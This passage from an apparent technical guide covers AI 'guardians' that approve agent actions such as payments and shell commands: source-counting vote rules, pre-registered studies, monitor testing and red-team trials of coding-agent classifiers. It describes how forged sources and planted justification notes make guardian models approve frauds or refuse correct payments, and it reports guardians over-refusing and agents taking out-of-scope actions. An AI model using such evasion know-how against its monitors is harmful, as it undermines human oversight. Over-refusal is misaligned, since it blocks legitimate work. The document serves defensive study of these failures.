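Designers of industrial shutdown systems make a similar choice, except that their sensors vote to stop the plant. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, requiring both of two sensors to vote for a shutdown reduces false alarms but doubles the chance of failing to stop when necessary. Requiring two votes out of three is common for gas turbines and compressors, because one bad sensor can't stop the plant or prevent a necessary shutdown by itself.

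None of these rules helps if all the guardians read the same forged invoice. The alternative is to run an action only if the guardians that approve it have, between them, read at least two independent sources of evidence. With one guardian per source, this is the same as requiring two approvals out of three, but the rules differ when several guardians share a source.

### Why weights cannot replace sources

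A safe rule has to survive forgeries, and a live rule has to survive the opposite attack, in which something persuades guardians to refuse a correct payment. Zanolini gives a four-guardian example in which no weighted vote can do both. Two models, X and Y, each run once on the invoice and once on the vendor record:

| | Reads the invoice | Reads the vendor record |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | weight a | weight c |
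| Model Y | weight b | weight d |

The payment runs if the weights of the reviewers who approve it add up to at least T. A forged invoice can make both of its readers, with weights a and b, approve a fraud, so the vote is safe only if a + b < T. A forged vendor record can do the same to its two readers, with weights c and d, so c + d must also be less than T. The four weights must therefore total less than 2T.

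Now suppose a misleading note causes model X to refuse a correct payment, whichever source it reads. The two copies of Y must then be enough to approve the payment, so b + d ≥ T. If a note misleads Y instead, the two copies of X must be enough, so a + c ≥ T. Adding these inequalities gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2T, which contradicts the first result.

Requiring two sources avoids this problem. The rule blocks the fraudulent payment because both reviewers read the same forged invoice. It allows the correct payment because the two copies of Y read two sources between them.

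### Twelve guardians on three sources

Zanolini tested these rules in October 2026 on four small open-weight models, one each from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families. Pairing each model with each of three sources gave twelve guardians. The sources were an invoice e-mail, the vendor record in the company's accounting system, and the vendor's portal. Each source contained enough information to check the payment. Every guardian also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's *justification*, a free-text note about why the payment was due. The payments and vendors were fictional. The attacks altered a source, the justification or both, and aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one refused.

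Zanolini *pre-registered* the first study, a pilot of 2,200 cases, by fixing the hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting the data. The pilot used a standard assumption from distributed computing, that a faulty participant can fail in either direction, so one list of the groups that fail together is enough. Two groups on that list together contained all twelve guardians, which in the standard theory means no rule can be both safe and live. The pre-registered criteria then ruled out a larger study.

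But the guardians in both of those groups had refused correct payments, and no attack had made either group approve a fraud. Zanolini concluded that wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate lists. Because this idea came from looking at the data, Zanolini tested it in a second pre-registered study with 6,560 new cases.

Wrong approvals came from the reviewers that read the altered source. This pattern held in 99.9% of the 3,120 fraud cases in the second study. Notes in the justification were much less effective at getting frauds approved. While Zanolini was developing them, no note made its target model approve more than 8.3% of frauds.

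Wrong refusals spread much further, because every guardian read the justification. Zanolini tested 38 notes written to persuade one or two of the model families to refuse correct payments. All 38 made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, averaged over its three sources. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the guardians, no model refused more than 6.7% of correct payments with any of the notes. Claude Code hides the agent's prose from its classifier to prevent unjustified approvals, and this result suggests that doing so can also prevent unjustified refusals.

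To compare the rules fairly, Zanolini set each one's thresholds and weights on half of the attacks, choosing the setting that blocked the fewest correct payments while approving at most 1% of frauds. The other half of the attacks gave these results:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve must approve | 0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| Any 5 of 12 | 0.1% | 33.2% |
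| Vote weighted by accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers have read two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

A simple count of approvals does badly. A forged source can produce four wrong approvals, so a safe count has to require at least five. But the most effective notes made eight to ten guardians refuse, leaving only two to four to approve a correct payment. Requiring five approvals blocks that payment, while the two-source rule allows it as long as the remaining guardians didn't all read the same source.

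The gap between 0.9% and 7.4% was one of the pre-registered predictions, and it held when Zanolini divided the attacks in four other ways. It narrowed to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when the half used to set the rules excluded the notes written for one model family. Many of the correct payments in the table were under attack, so a company should not expect either figure in ordinary use.

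### When no rule can work

Suppose three guardians each read a different source, and a payment runs only if guardians reading at least two sources approve it. If an attack makes one guardian refuse a correct payment, the other two still approve it, so it runs. If a single forged source supports a fraudulent payment, only the guardian reading that source approves it, so it doesn't run.

Suppose an attack makes two of three guardians refuse a legitimate payment, so that only the guardian that reads the vendor record approves it. On another day, someone might forge the vendor record, and that guardian alone would approve a fraudulent payment. The approvals and refusals are identical on both days, so any rule for combining them has to give the same answer. If the rule runs the payment, it is unsafe because it allows the fraud, and if it refuses, it is not live because it blocks the legitimate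 payment. This problem exists even if the two attacks never happen together.

In general, let M be the set of all guardians, A any group that one attack could make approve a bad action, and R any group that one attack could make refuse a good one. For factual checks, a safe and live rule exists exactly when

A ∪ R ≠ M for every such A and R.

For every pair of attacks, there must be at least one guardian that neither attack deceives. When each attack deceives only guardians from a single source, this condition fails only if, for some attack, all the guardians it does not deceive come from a single source.

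Zanolini pre-registered the prediction that the twelve guardians would meet this condition, but they did not. One note made ten of them refuse at least half of the correct payments. The other two, a Qwen and a Gemma, both read the invoice, so a forged invoice could have made both approve a fraud. Under the terms fixed in advance, Zanolini reports the negative result that no rule over these twelve guardians is both safe and live against every attack in the study.

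The failure was narrow, since the condition held in 75% of random resamples of the data and 80% was required. Several of the ten also refused only slightly more than half of the payments, so many payments still had approval from a reader of another source. In a separate test, Zanolini chose the most damaging attack for each rule and measured its effect on new payments. Under these attacks, the two-source rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote 60% and the majority rule 100%.

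Adding one rule engine restored the condition. It compared the payment's fields with the vendor record and did not read the justification, so no note could change its decision. With the note that had caused the failure, the approvers were now the two invoice readers and the rule engine, which together had read two sources. With all thirteen guardians, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote blocked 5.8%. This comparison was also pre-registered.

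A rule engine can still be wrong if someone forges its record. An attacker who could forge one record and persuade every language model on the same payment would defeat a system with a single rule engine. To stay live against that attacker, a system needs three guardians that can't be persuaded, each using an independent record, so that two remain after the forgery. Zanolini concedes that such a system wouldn't need language models at all. But in this study, only the vendor record was a table of fields. The invoice was an e-mail and the portal was a web page, so something had to read them before a rule engine could check them.

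### The same test on frontier models

Zanolini then gave a sample of 340 pilot cases to larger models, without pre-registration. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra returned 2,040 verdicts between them and were wrong only when the source they read contained altered payment details. Gemini 4 Argon did the same, except that it also refused one correct payment because of a planted note. With the Opus and Astra guardians, every rule that required two sources but not all three made no errors, so this test can't show any advantage for counting sources over counting votes. Requiring every guardian to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because guardians that read an altered source refused.

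DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, is much larger than the four small ones but was no less affected by the notes than some of them. Notes in the justification made it refuse 45% of the correct payments they targeted. With a copy of DeepSeek checking each of the three sources, the two-source rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments, and no other rule did better, because a note that worked on one copy tended to work on all of them. Counting sources therefore helps most in a group of different models, where a note can work on some guardians and not others.

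The attacks in this comparison were written for the small models. Zanolini also had two other models write attacks specifically for Opus. The first model's attacks caused no wrong verdicts in 640 attempts. The second model's attacks got no frauds approved in 320 attempts, but they caused Opus to refuse 11 of 320 correct payments. All 11 refusals came from one attack, which added a stray line to the invoice e-mails that looked like a sign of tampering. In a follow-up, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when that line was present, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none.

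That kind of caution is sensible in a person, but it could stop many payments under an all-must-approve rule. In Zanolini's example, a rule engine checks the vendor record and a separate model checks each of the other two sources. If each model independently refuses 30% of correct payments, requiring all three approvals lets through only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them. The two-source rule blocks a payment only when both models refuse it, so it lets through 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%.

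### What the payment results depend on

Zanolini's guardians check whether a payment matches the request and the records. If an employee has been tricked into requesting a payment, or a criminal has taken over the employee's account, the payment can still match both, in which case every guardian will approve it. Preventing this requires other controls, such as having two people authorise the request.

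The two-source rule is also safe only if persuasion cannot produce wrong approvals across several sources. That held for every model Zanolini tested, but partly because of the guardians' instructions. Under the first version of the instructions, before any attacks, the Llama guardian checking the vendor record approved 6 of 20 plain frauds. Zanolini rewrote the instructions to require a field-by-field comparison, and says this plausibly produced the clean results. Those results may well not hold in coding. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands that users had not approved, and Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasion made guardians of coding agents let harmful actions through. A note that could mislead the guardians of several sources at once would defeat the rule.

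The sources must also be independent, as Zanolini's were by design. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for payments and examine how often real records are independent. They find the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to falsify every record of a fact, counting a list and its copy as one.

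By that measure, independent records are scarce. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, about 75% had been listed by only one authority, and about 15% by three or more. Even that 15% is an upper limit, because authorities that look separate may share information. Pandey and colleagues also examined 450 software packages for evidence of which code repository each came from. About 16% of the packages appeared to have three independent records, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so no package had three independent records.

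With two independent sources, one of them corrupted, a rule for combining them can detect a disagreement but not identify which source is right, so the system has to stop and ask. With three, the two honest sources outvote the corrupted one. In general, recovering the right value when k sources are corrupted takes more than 2k sources in total.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with five sources, at most one corrupted, and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four of the models followed false instructions in the corrupted source, and an agent that trusted them made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. The rule that compared the sources made no wrong payments, though with 54 attacks per model, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

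Some facts have only one source, such as the supplier's account number in Pandey and colleagues' model of a payment. Pandey and colleagues prove that no rule can detect a corrupted value from that source alone. Their system instead relies on records that they assume an attacker can't change. The bank must confirm that the account belongs to the named supplier, and the account must be on a list the company made when it first took the supplier on.

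### Judgements with no independent record

Zanolini expects the results to carry over to refunds, access requests and changes of bank details, since a guardian can check each of these against records that the requester doesn't control. Nobody has tested this yet. He and Yu have written 120 test tasks of this kind but report no results from real models. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly shows that nothing is using the copy, while network traffic and the database's own status show active users. Three guardians that rely on the monitoring service might approve the deletion, but if each read a different record, two of the three would see active users and have good reason to refuse.

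It is harder to judge whether an e-mail to a customer is appropriate, because there may be no record to check it against, and reviewers can only read the same e-mail. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading in 5% of cases, even a very large panel of excellent reviewers will be wrong about 5% of the time.

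Language models fall short of that limit because they also share mistakes in reading the evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent votes, and that better weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Unanimous approval can be a warning sign. *Too good to be true* (2016) calculates the strength of eyewitness evidence from police line-ups when one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect. Under that assumption, ten witnesses who all pick the same person are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Honest witnesses often make mistakes, so ten would rarely all agree, and a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to guardians only on questions they often get wrong. Accurate guardians checking a payment against good records should all agree.

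Competent reviewers can also disagree about a judgement without any of them being at fault. Zanolini notes that the system then needs a stricter condition to settle on one outcome. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) states that no three groups that might each fail together may include all the reviewers between them. If at most one reviewer might fail, the system needs at least four reviewers instead of three. It can then require three matching verdicts from the four for a decision. Any two groups of three share at least two reviewers, at least one of which is working properly, so the system can't both approve and refuse the same action. The decision can still be wrong, and Zanolini did not test any judgements of this kind.

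A builder can often leave less to judgement by having separate guardians check recorded facts. For example, when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the repository shows who created each branch, when it last changed and whether it has been merged. It doesn't show whether a colleague still wants an unmerged branch, and adding more models to the panel won't reveal that, so the system should ask the colleague.

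## Testing the guardian before relying on it

One version of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications, had a detector that searched the model's output for forbidden patterns. The detector correctly reported matches, but the application released the output anyway because no code connected the detector's result to the decision to block. Liao (2026) reproduced this fault and 17 related ones across 11 software projects in *Monitor-Validity Failures*.

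That detector could have done very well on an accuracy test. A builder should therefore first test the guardian's placement, by checking that no action subject to review can run without its approval. The builder should next test the guardian's accuracy, then its independence from the agent. Finally, outsiders should test it with cases the builder has never seen.

### Breaking the guardian on purpose

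A placement test needs a harmless action with a visible effect, such as creating an empty file in a test folder. The builder first runs it with the guardian working and approving, and checks that the file appears. Otherwise the later tests might pass only because the action never worked. The builder then tries the action again under each of these faults:

- The guardian's process has stopped.
- Its reply arrives after the time limit.
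- It returns an error.
- Its verdict arrives as garbled text.
- The executor receives an approval that the guardian issued for a different action.

The file should never appear. The builder should check for it directly, because a log can record a refusal even when the action ran. Even careful designs fail some of these tests. Jing's four-role system was built to fail closed, but it did not do so for 4 of 32 deliberately introduced faults.

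*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to create such faults without changing the agent's code. Small interceptors between the agent and its guardrail checks delay a response, raise an error, corrupt the data or override a verdict. Overriding a verdict also tests the auditor, which should detect that an action ran after a refusal.

The tests can be faulty too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which catalogues silent failures in a working agent system, recommends deliberately breaking each guard and confirming that its test then fails. This practice exposed 67 checks that verified nothing, as well as guards that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code.

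A guardian may receive most actions but miss those that arrive in a new format. To test for this, Liao plants a *canary*, a known marker that the guardian should always refuse, in exactly one place, such as a new type of request. The tester then checks separately whether the guardian received the marker and whether its refusal stopped the action. In the NeMo case, the detector received the marker, but its refusal did not stop the application from acting. In other cases, the guardian read a message's text but not the field containing the forbidden tool call, or it inspected text but not a newly supported image. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected blocking or another enforcement decision.

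Liao selected cases that were practical to reproduce, so the count doesn't show how common such faults are. But all of them were found through repairs to changing software, which is a good reason to repeat the placement tests whenever the agent, the guardian or the framework between them changes.

Some consequential actions may never reach the guardian because its builder exempted them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) examined 253 actions that changed something while Claude Code was running in auto mode. The classifier never reviewed 36.8% of them, because they were edits to files inside the project. A builder can find such gaps by listing every change a test task made and matching each one to a verdict.

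### What each kind of test case can show

Three kinds of cases are available for measuring accuracy, and each leaves something out.

| Cases | What they can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | How often the guardian blocks ordinary work, and how long it takes | Most dangers, because they are rare |
| Real incidents | The miss rate on mistakes that agents actually make | Incidents that nobody noticed |
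| Constructed cases | The miss rate on dangers that have not happened yet | Whatever their writers did not think of |

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured false blocks on their own traffic. To measure misses, Anthropic used 52 real incidents, while Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contained too few examples of the rarer dangers. Someone had refused or flagged each of Anthropic's incidents, so the set excludes mistakes that looked sensible enough for everyone to overlook. The true miss rate may therefore be higher than the measured one.

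Constructed test cases can be too similar to the ones the builder had in mind while writing the guardian. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that zero false blocks in 10,000 samples puts the true rate below about 0.04%. It adds that its baseline of templated samples cannot show whether the gate catches kinds of hostile content it was not tuned for.

Testing a guardian only on dangerous actions can't show whether it refuses too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses matched cases to detect excessive refusal. Its main test has 40 scenarios, each with four cases that share an operation but differ in permission. A scenario counts as correct only if the guardian gets all four cases right. A guardian that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 0.8⁴ = 41% of scenarios. Four ways of setting up the review scored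 22, 0, 11 and 34 out of 40, so the format in which a builder asks for a verdict can greatly affect a guardian's accuracy.

Assessors also have to decide what the right verdict was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains how to do this for a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The log should contain the monitor's version, its full input and its verdict. Assessors set a rule for the correct verdict in advance, without using the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, they can often apply the rule to what happened next. If it intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. For a software agent, the builder can sometimes run the refused command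 on a copy of the system to see what it would have done.

### How much a percentage is worth

Auto mode missed 9 of 52 incidents, or 17%. With so few incidents, the *95% confidence interval*, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 9% to 30%. Rates of 9% and 30% would lead to very different decisions about a production database. Narrowing the range to between 14% and 20% would take about 600 incidents. Even then, the range would account only for sampling luck, not for incidents nobody noticed.

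The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how common dangerous actions are. With a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, only about 8 of 48 refusals are correct if 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. If 100 are dangerous, about 83 of 123 refusals are correct. A guardian's refusals can therefore be mostly wrong at one company and mostly right at another, even if its error rates are the same at both.

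The same example shows why the guardian's misses are hard to find in real traffic. About 2 of the 9,952 actions the guardian approved are dangerous, so a person reading approvals at random would have to read thousands to find one.

A guardian that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on *p* of about 3/n. For zero successful attacks in 720 attempts, that bound is about 0.4%.

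But if those 720 attempts are 72 scenarios run ten times each, they may not be independent. A guardian that blocks an attack once will probably block it again. If repeats always give the same result, the test contains only 72 pieces of evidence, and the limit rises to about 4%. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective sample size:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. With n = 720, m = 10 and r = 0.5, the effective size is 131 and the limit is about 2.3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims in the worst case.

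Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a guardian's verdicts vary. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A builder who changed the instructions between two such runs could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

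### Rules that only the tester knows

Ji and colleagues found a miss rate of 81.0% for auto mode, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which targets the agent could touch, so, as they acknowledge, their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

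In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar coding agent. They recorded every proposed action and the guardian's verdict. They also required approval for commands inside Codex's sandbox, so its guardian reviewed more actions than usual. The three guardians approved between 54% and 93% of *out-of-scope* actions, those affecting something outside the permitted targets. Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

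In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the guardian approved the action. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands.

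The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the guardians judge the same recorded actions again.

| Guardian | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
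| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the guardians had not simply become stricter. Most of the original misses came from missing information rather than poor judgement, and knowing this helps the builder decide what to fix. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but real users' instructions are often incomplete or wrong. A published miss rate should therefore come with a description of what the requests stated and what the guardian could read.

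The remaining errors had different causes. In one run, Codex's guardian rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a remark that the effect was small or reversible. A builder who reads only the verdicts would not discover that the guardian had approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised.

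### Testing independence

The builder can also test the guardian's independence by resubmitting recorded actions to it without running them. Each comparison should change one thing and include a new review under the original set-up, because verdicts vary between reviews of the same action.

A builder can test a guardian by changing the model behind it. If the new model catches many of the old one's misses, the old one probably shared a blind spot with the agent or was weaker. The builder has to check both misses and false blocks before concluding that the new model is better. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's classifier with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus declined to answer all 197 requests that reached the classifier's reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks on 224 authorised actions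 from another test rose from 23 to 134. With stronger models from the same companies, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to be more lenient towards an action when it appears as their own previous step. To check a guardian for this bias, the builder can submit each action twice, once in the form the guardian normally receives and once in a new conversation that doesn't show who proposed it. If the guardian approves fewer actions in the new conversation, its usual approvals depend partly on something other than the action.

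Removing one input at a time shows which inputs a guardian relies on. If it approves far fewer dangerous actions without the agent's explanation, it was relying on the agent's word. The test can also show that the guardian needs an input. Yang and colleagues built a common test procedure and ran it with nine models. When the request stated the scope, the guardian missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without earlier command results and 4% with them. A cancellation command may contain only a job number, and the earlier results show whose job it is.

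How much an input helps a guardian can depend on its other inputs. For example, knowing who owns a job doesn't help a guardian that has no rule about ownership. With the original vague requests, adding command results left the overall miss rate about the same, at 62% compared with 58% without them.

**Testing should measure how often the policy and guardian fail together.** The guardian may miss a much larger share of the agent's own dangerous actions than of those written by testers. For example, it might miss 40 of 400 written cases (10%) but 16 of 40 dangerous actions that the agent proposed (40%). The 95% intervals are about 7% to 13% and 26% to 55%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The builder should use the 40% rate when estimating the risk in service.

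When a guardian misses mistakes made by an agent that uses the same model, the two may share blind spots, or the mistakes may be harder for any reviewer to recognise. To find out which, the builder can collect mistakes from two agents that use different models and have a guardian built on each model review all of them. If each guardian does worse on the agent that uses its own model, shared blind spots are probably the cause. If both do worse on the same agent, that agent's mistakes are probably harder to recognise.

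Yang and colleagues' results also show a common-cause failure that changing models would not have fixed. The agents proposed out-of-scope actions, and the guardians approved them, because neither had been given the rule stating the scope. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

### Bringing in outsiders

If a builder keeps correcting a guardian against the same cases, the guardian eventually becomes fitted to those cases. The final test should therefore use a *held-out set*, a set of cases that people outside the company write and the builder never sees.

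Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week trial of this kind on auto mode. In Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the company describes three methods. Its testers inserted dangerous actions of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks, and made attacks that adapted to the guardian. According to Anthropic, which worked with Apollo on the trial, the cycle had three steps:

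1. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with recommendations.
2. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more facts about the user's systems.
3. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is better evidence because the combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. Old misses that remained would account for 6 points of that, and new misses for nearly 2. So most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic did not publish the false-block rates before and after the changes, which would show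 how much of the gain came from stricter verdicts. It warns against using the 7% as an estimate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo's advice to builders is mostly about what to decide before testing. For example, a guardian could block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when someone publishes it. Blocking early stops more harmless work, while blocking late leaves fewer chances to catch the harm. A tester can't label a case correctly until the builder has made that choice. Apollo plans to repeat such tests when new versions of a guardian are released.

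Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test. The test used 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic, in which a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a guardian | Attacks that succeeded with a guardian |
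|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0%, with auto mode |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83%, with Auto-review |

The zero is a good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is almost no evidence of how well the guardian works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks left to stop, and it cut successful attacks by about 70%.

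The zero result also supports only the upper limits calculated above, about 0.4% if all 720 attempts on a model are independent and about 4% if only the scenarios are. Running the same scenarios on three models doesn't add scenarios. Auto-review's 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, with an interval of about 4% to 8% if the attempts are independent and about 2% to 14% if only the scenarios are. Without a guardian, Codex is clearly worse than Claude Code in this test even with the wider interval, but the comparison between the guarded products is less certain.

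The testers had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not part of the comparison. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and the 5.83% figure may not apply to that version.

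Even if every attack in one set fails, attacks in another set may succeed. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an outside researcher's claim that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked 80% of the time.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, by this rule, testing for aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would take more than a century, even with 1,000 copies running at once.

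Engineers can reduce the testing if, before it starts, they have good reasons to think the system contains no faults, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof and careful review. If they are 95% confident of this, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely, by Bloomfield and Rushby's figures. The method behind this is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is. The conservative version requires only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with them and gives the least favourable answer (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

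Let *a* be the prior confidence that the guardian has no faults, and *p* its failure rate if it does have some. After *n* tests without failure, the chance of passing another *m* is

[a + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [a + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Nobody knows *p*, so the assessor uses the value that makes this chance smallest. A very high *p* would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon. The worst value is in between. For large *n*, the results are:

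| Prior confidence in no faults | Worst-case chance of passing another n | Worst-case chance of passing another 10n |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Most of the confidence in the last column comes from the work done before testing. With a prior of 95%, passing the tests raises the worst-case figure for the longer period by less than two percentage points.

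Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by claiming less at the start. Only a few copies of a system are in service in the first year, so engineers might need confidence in just 100,000 hours of operation. If each hour of testing supports ten hours of operation, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies running. The first year's operation then provides evidence for a claim covering more hours in the second year, when more copies are in use. They call this *bootstrapping*.

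Prior evidence can help even if a guardian is imperfect. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who is 90% confident that a car's safety monitor meets a strict engineering target and needs 95% confidence in a weaker claim. As a simplified example, suppose the target is one wrong verdict in a million and the claim is fewer than one in 10,000. The 3/n rule, which uses no prior evidence, requires 30,000 correct verdicts in a row, but the 90% prior reduces that to about 7,500.

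If the next verdict is wrong, the assessor's confidence drops from 95% to about 15%, because a guardian that met the target would be very unlikely to make such an error. Regaining 95% takes more than 46,000 further correct verdicts. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that one type of error is almost impossible, a single known error can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later correct verdicts restores it.

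These savings apply mainly to simple guardians. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems with machine learning may not qualify for the method, because traditional assurance can't supply the prior confidence it needs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore proposes getting the stronger prior from a separate safety subsystem without machine learning. To claim a miss rate of 1%, the builder of a language-model guardian needs about 300 independent cases without a miss, or about 3,000 to claim 0.1%.

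*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when test results may be correlated and prior evidence is weak, a long run of successes can eventually lower the confidence an assessor can justify. The successes might come from a system that isn't quite reliable enough but whose results tend to repeat.

Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new operating area and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Without evidence from the old area, the worst-case confidence that the car meets its safety target is 84.4%. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old area raise it to 89.9%, and further scenarios from there add almost nothing. A guardian that performed well in a staging environment should likewise be tested again before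 it reviews actions in production.

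## Setting up the auditor and watching the guardian in use

Tests before deployment measure a guardian against the actions and systems that exist at the time. After release, developers update the agent, users connect it to new services, and someone may rewrite the guardian's rules. During this period, the most serious actions need the auditor's approval as well as the guardian's before they run. For all other actions, the auditor checks the record afterwards to see whether the guardian received the ones it should have reviewed and judged them well.

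### A second approval before the gravest actions

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, describe a system of this kind for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agent has no credentials. It submits a proposal, which the system turns into an *execution contract*, a structured description of the action, its target, the conditions it needs and how to undo it. The system then scores the possible consequences:

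R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

Here B is how many resources and services the action affects, P is any extra access it needs, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the five weights by replaying past incidents. The score, together with the organisation's policy, determines which approvals the action needs:

| Example | Approvals needed |
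|---|---|
| Restart a service that stores no data | policy rules |
| Roll back a software release | policy rules and a panel of automated validators |
| Change a firewall or export logs | policy rules, the panel and human signatures |
| Delete audit logs | the agent may never do this |

The policy rules act as the guardian, and the validators and people who sign do the auditor's first job.

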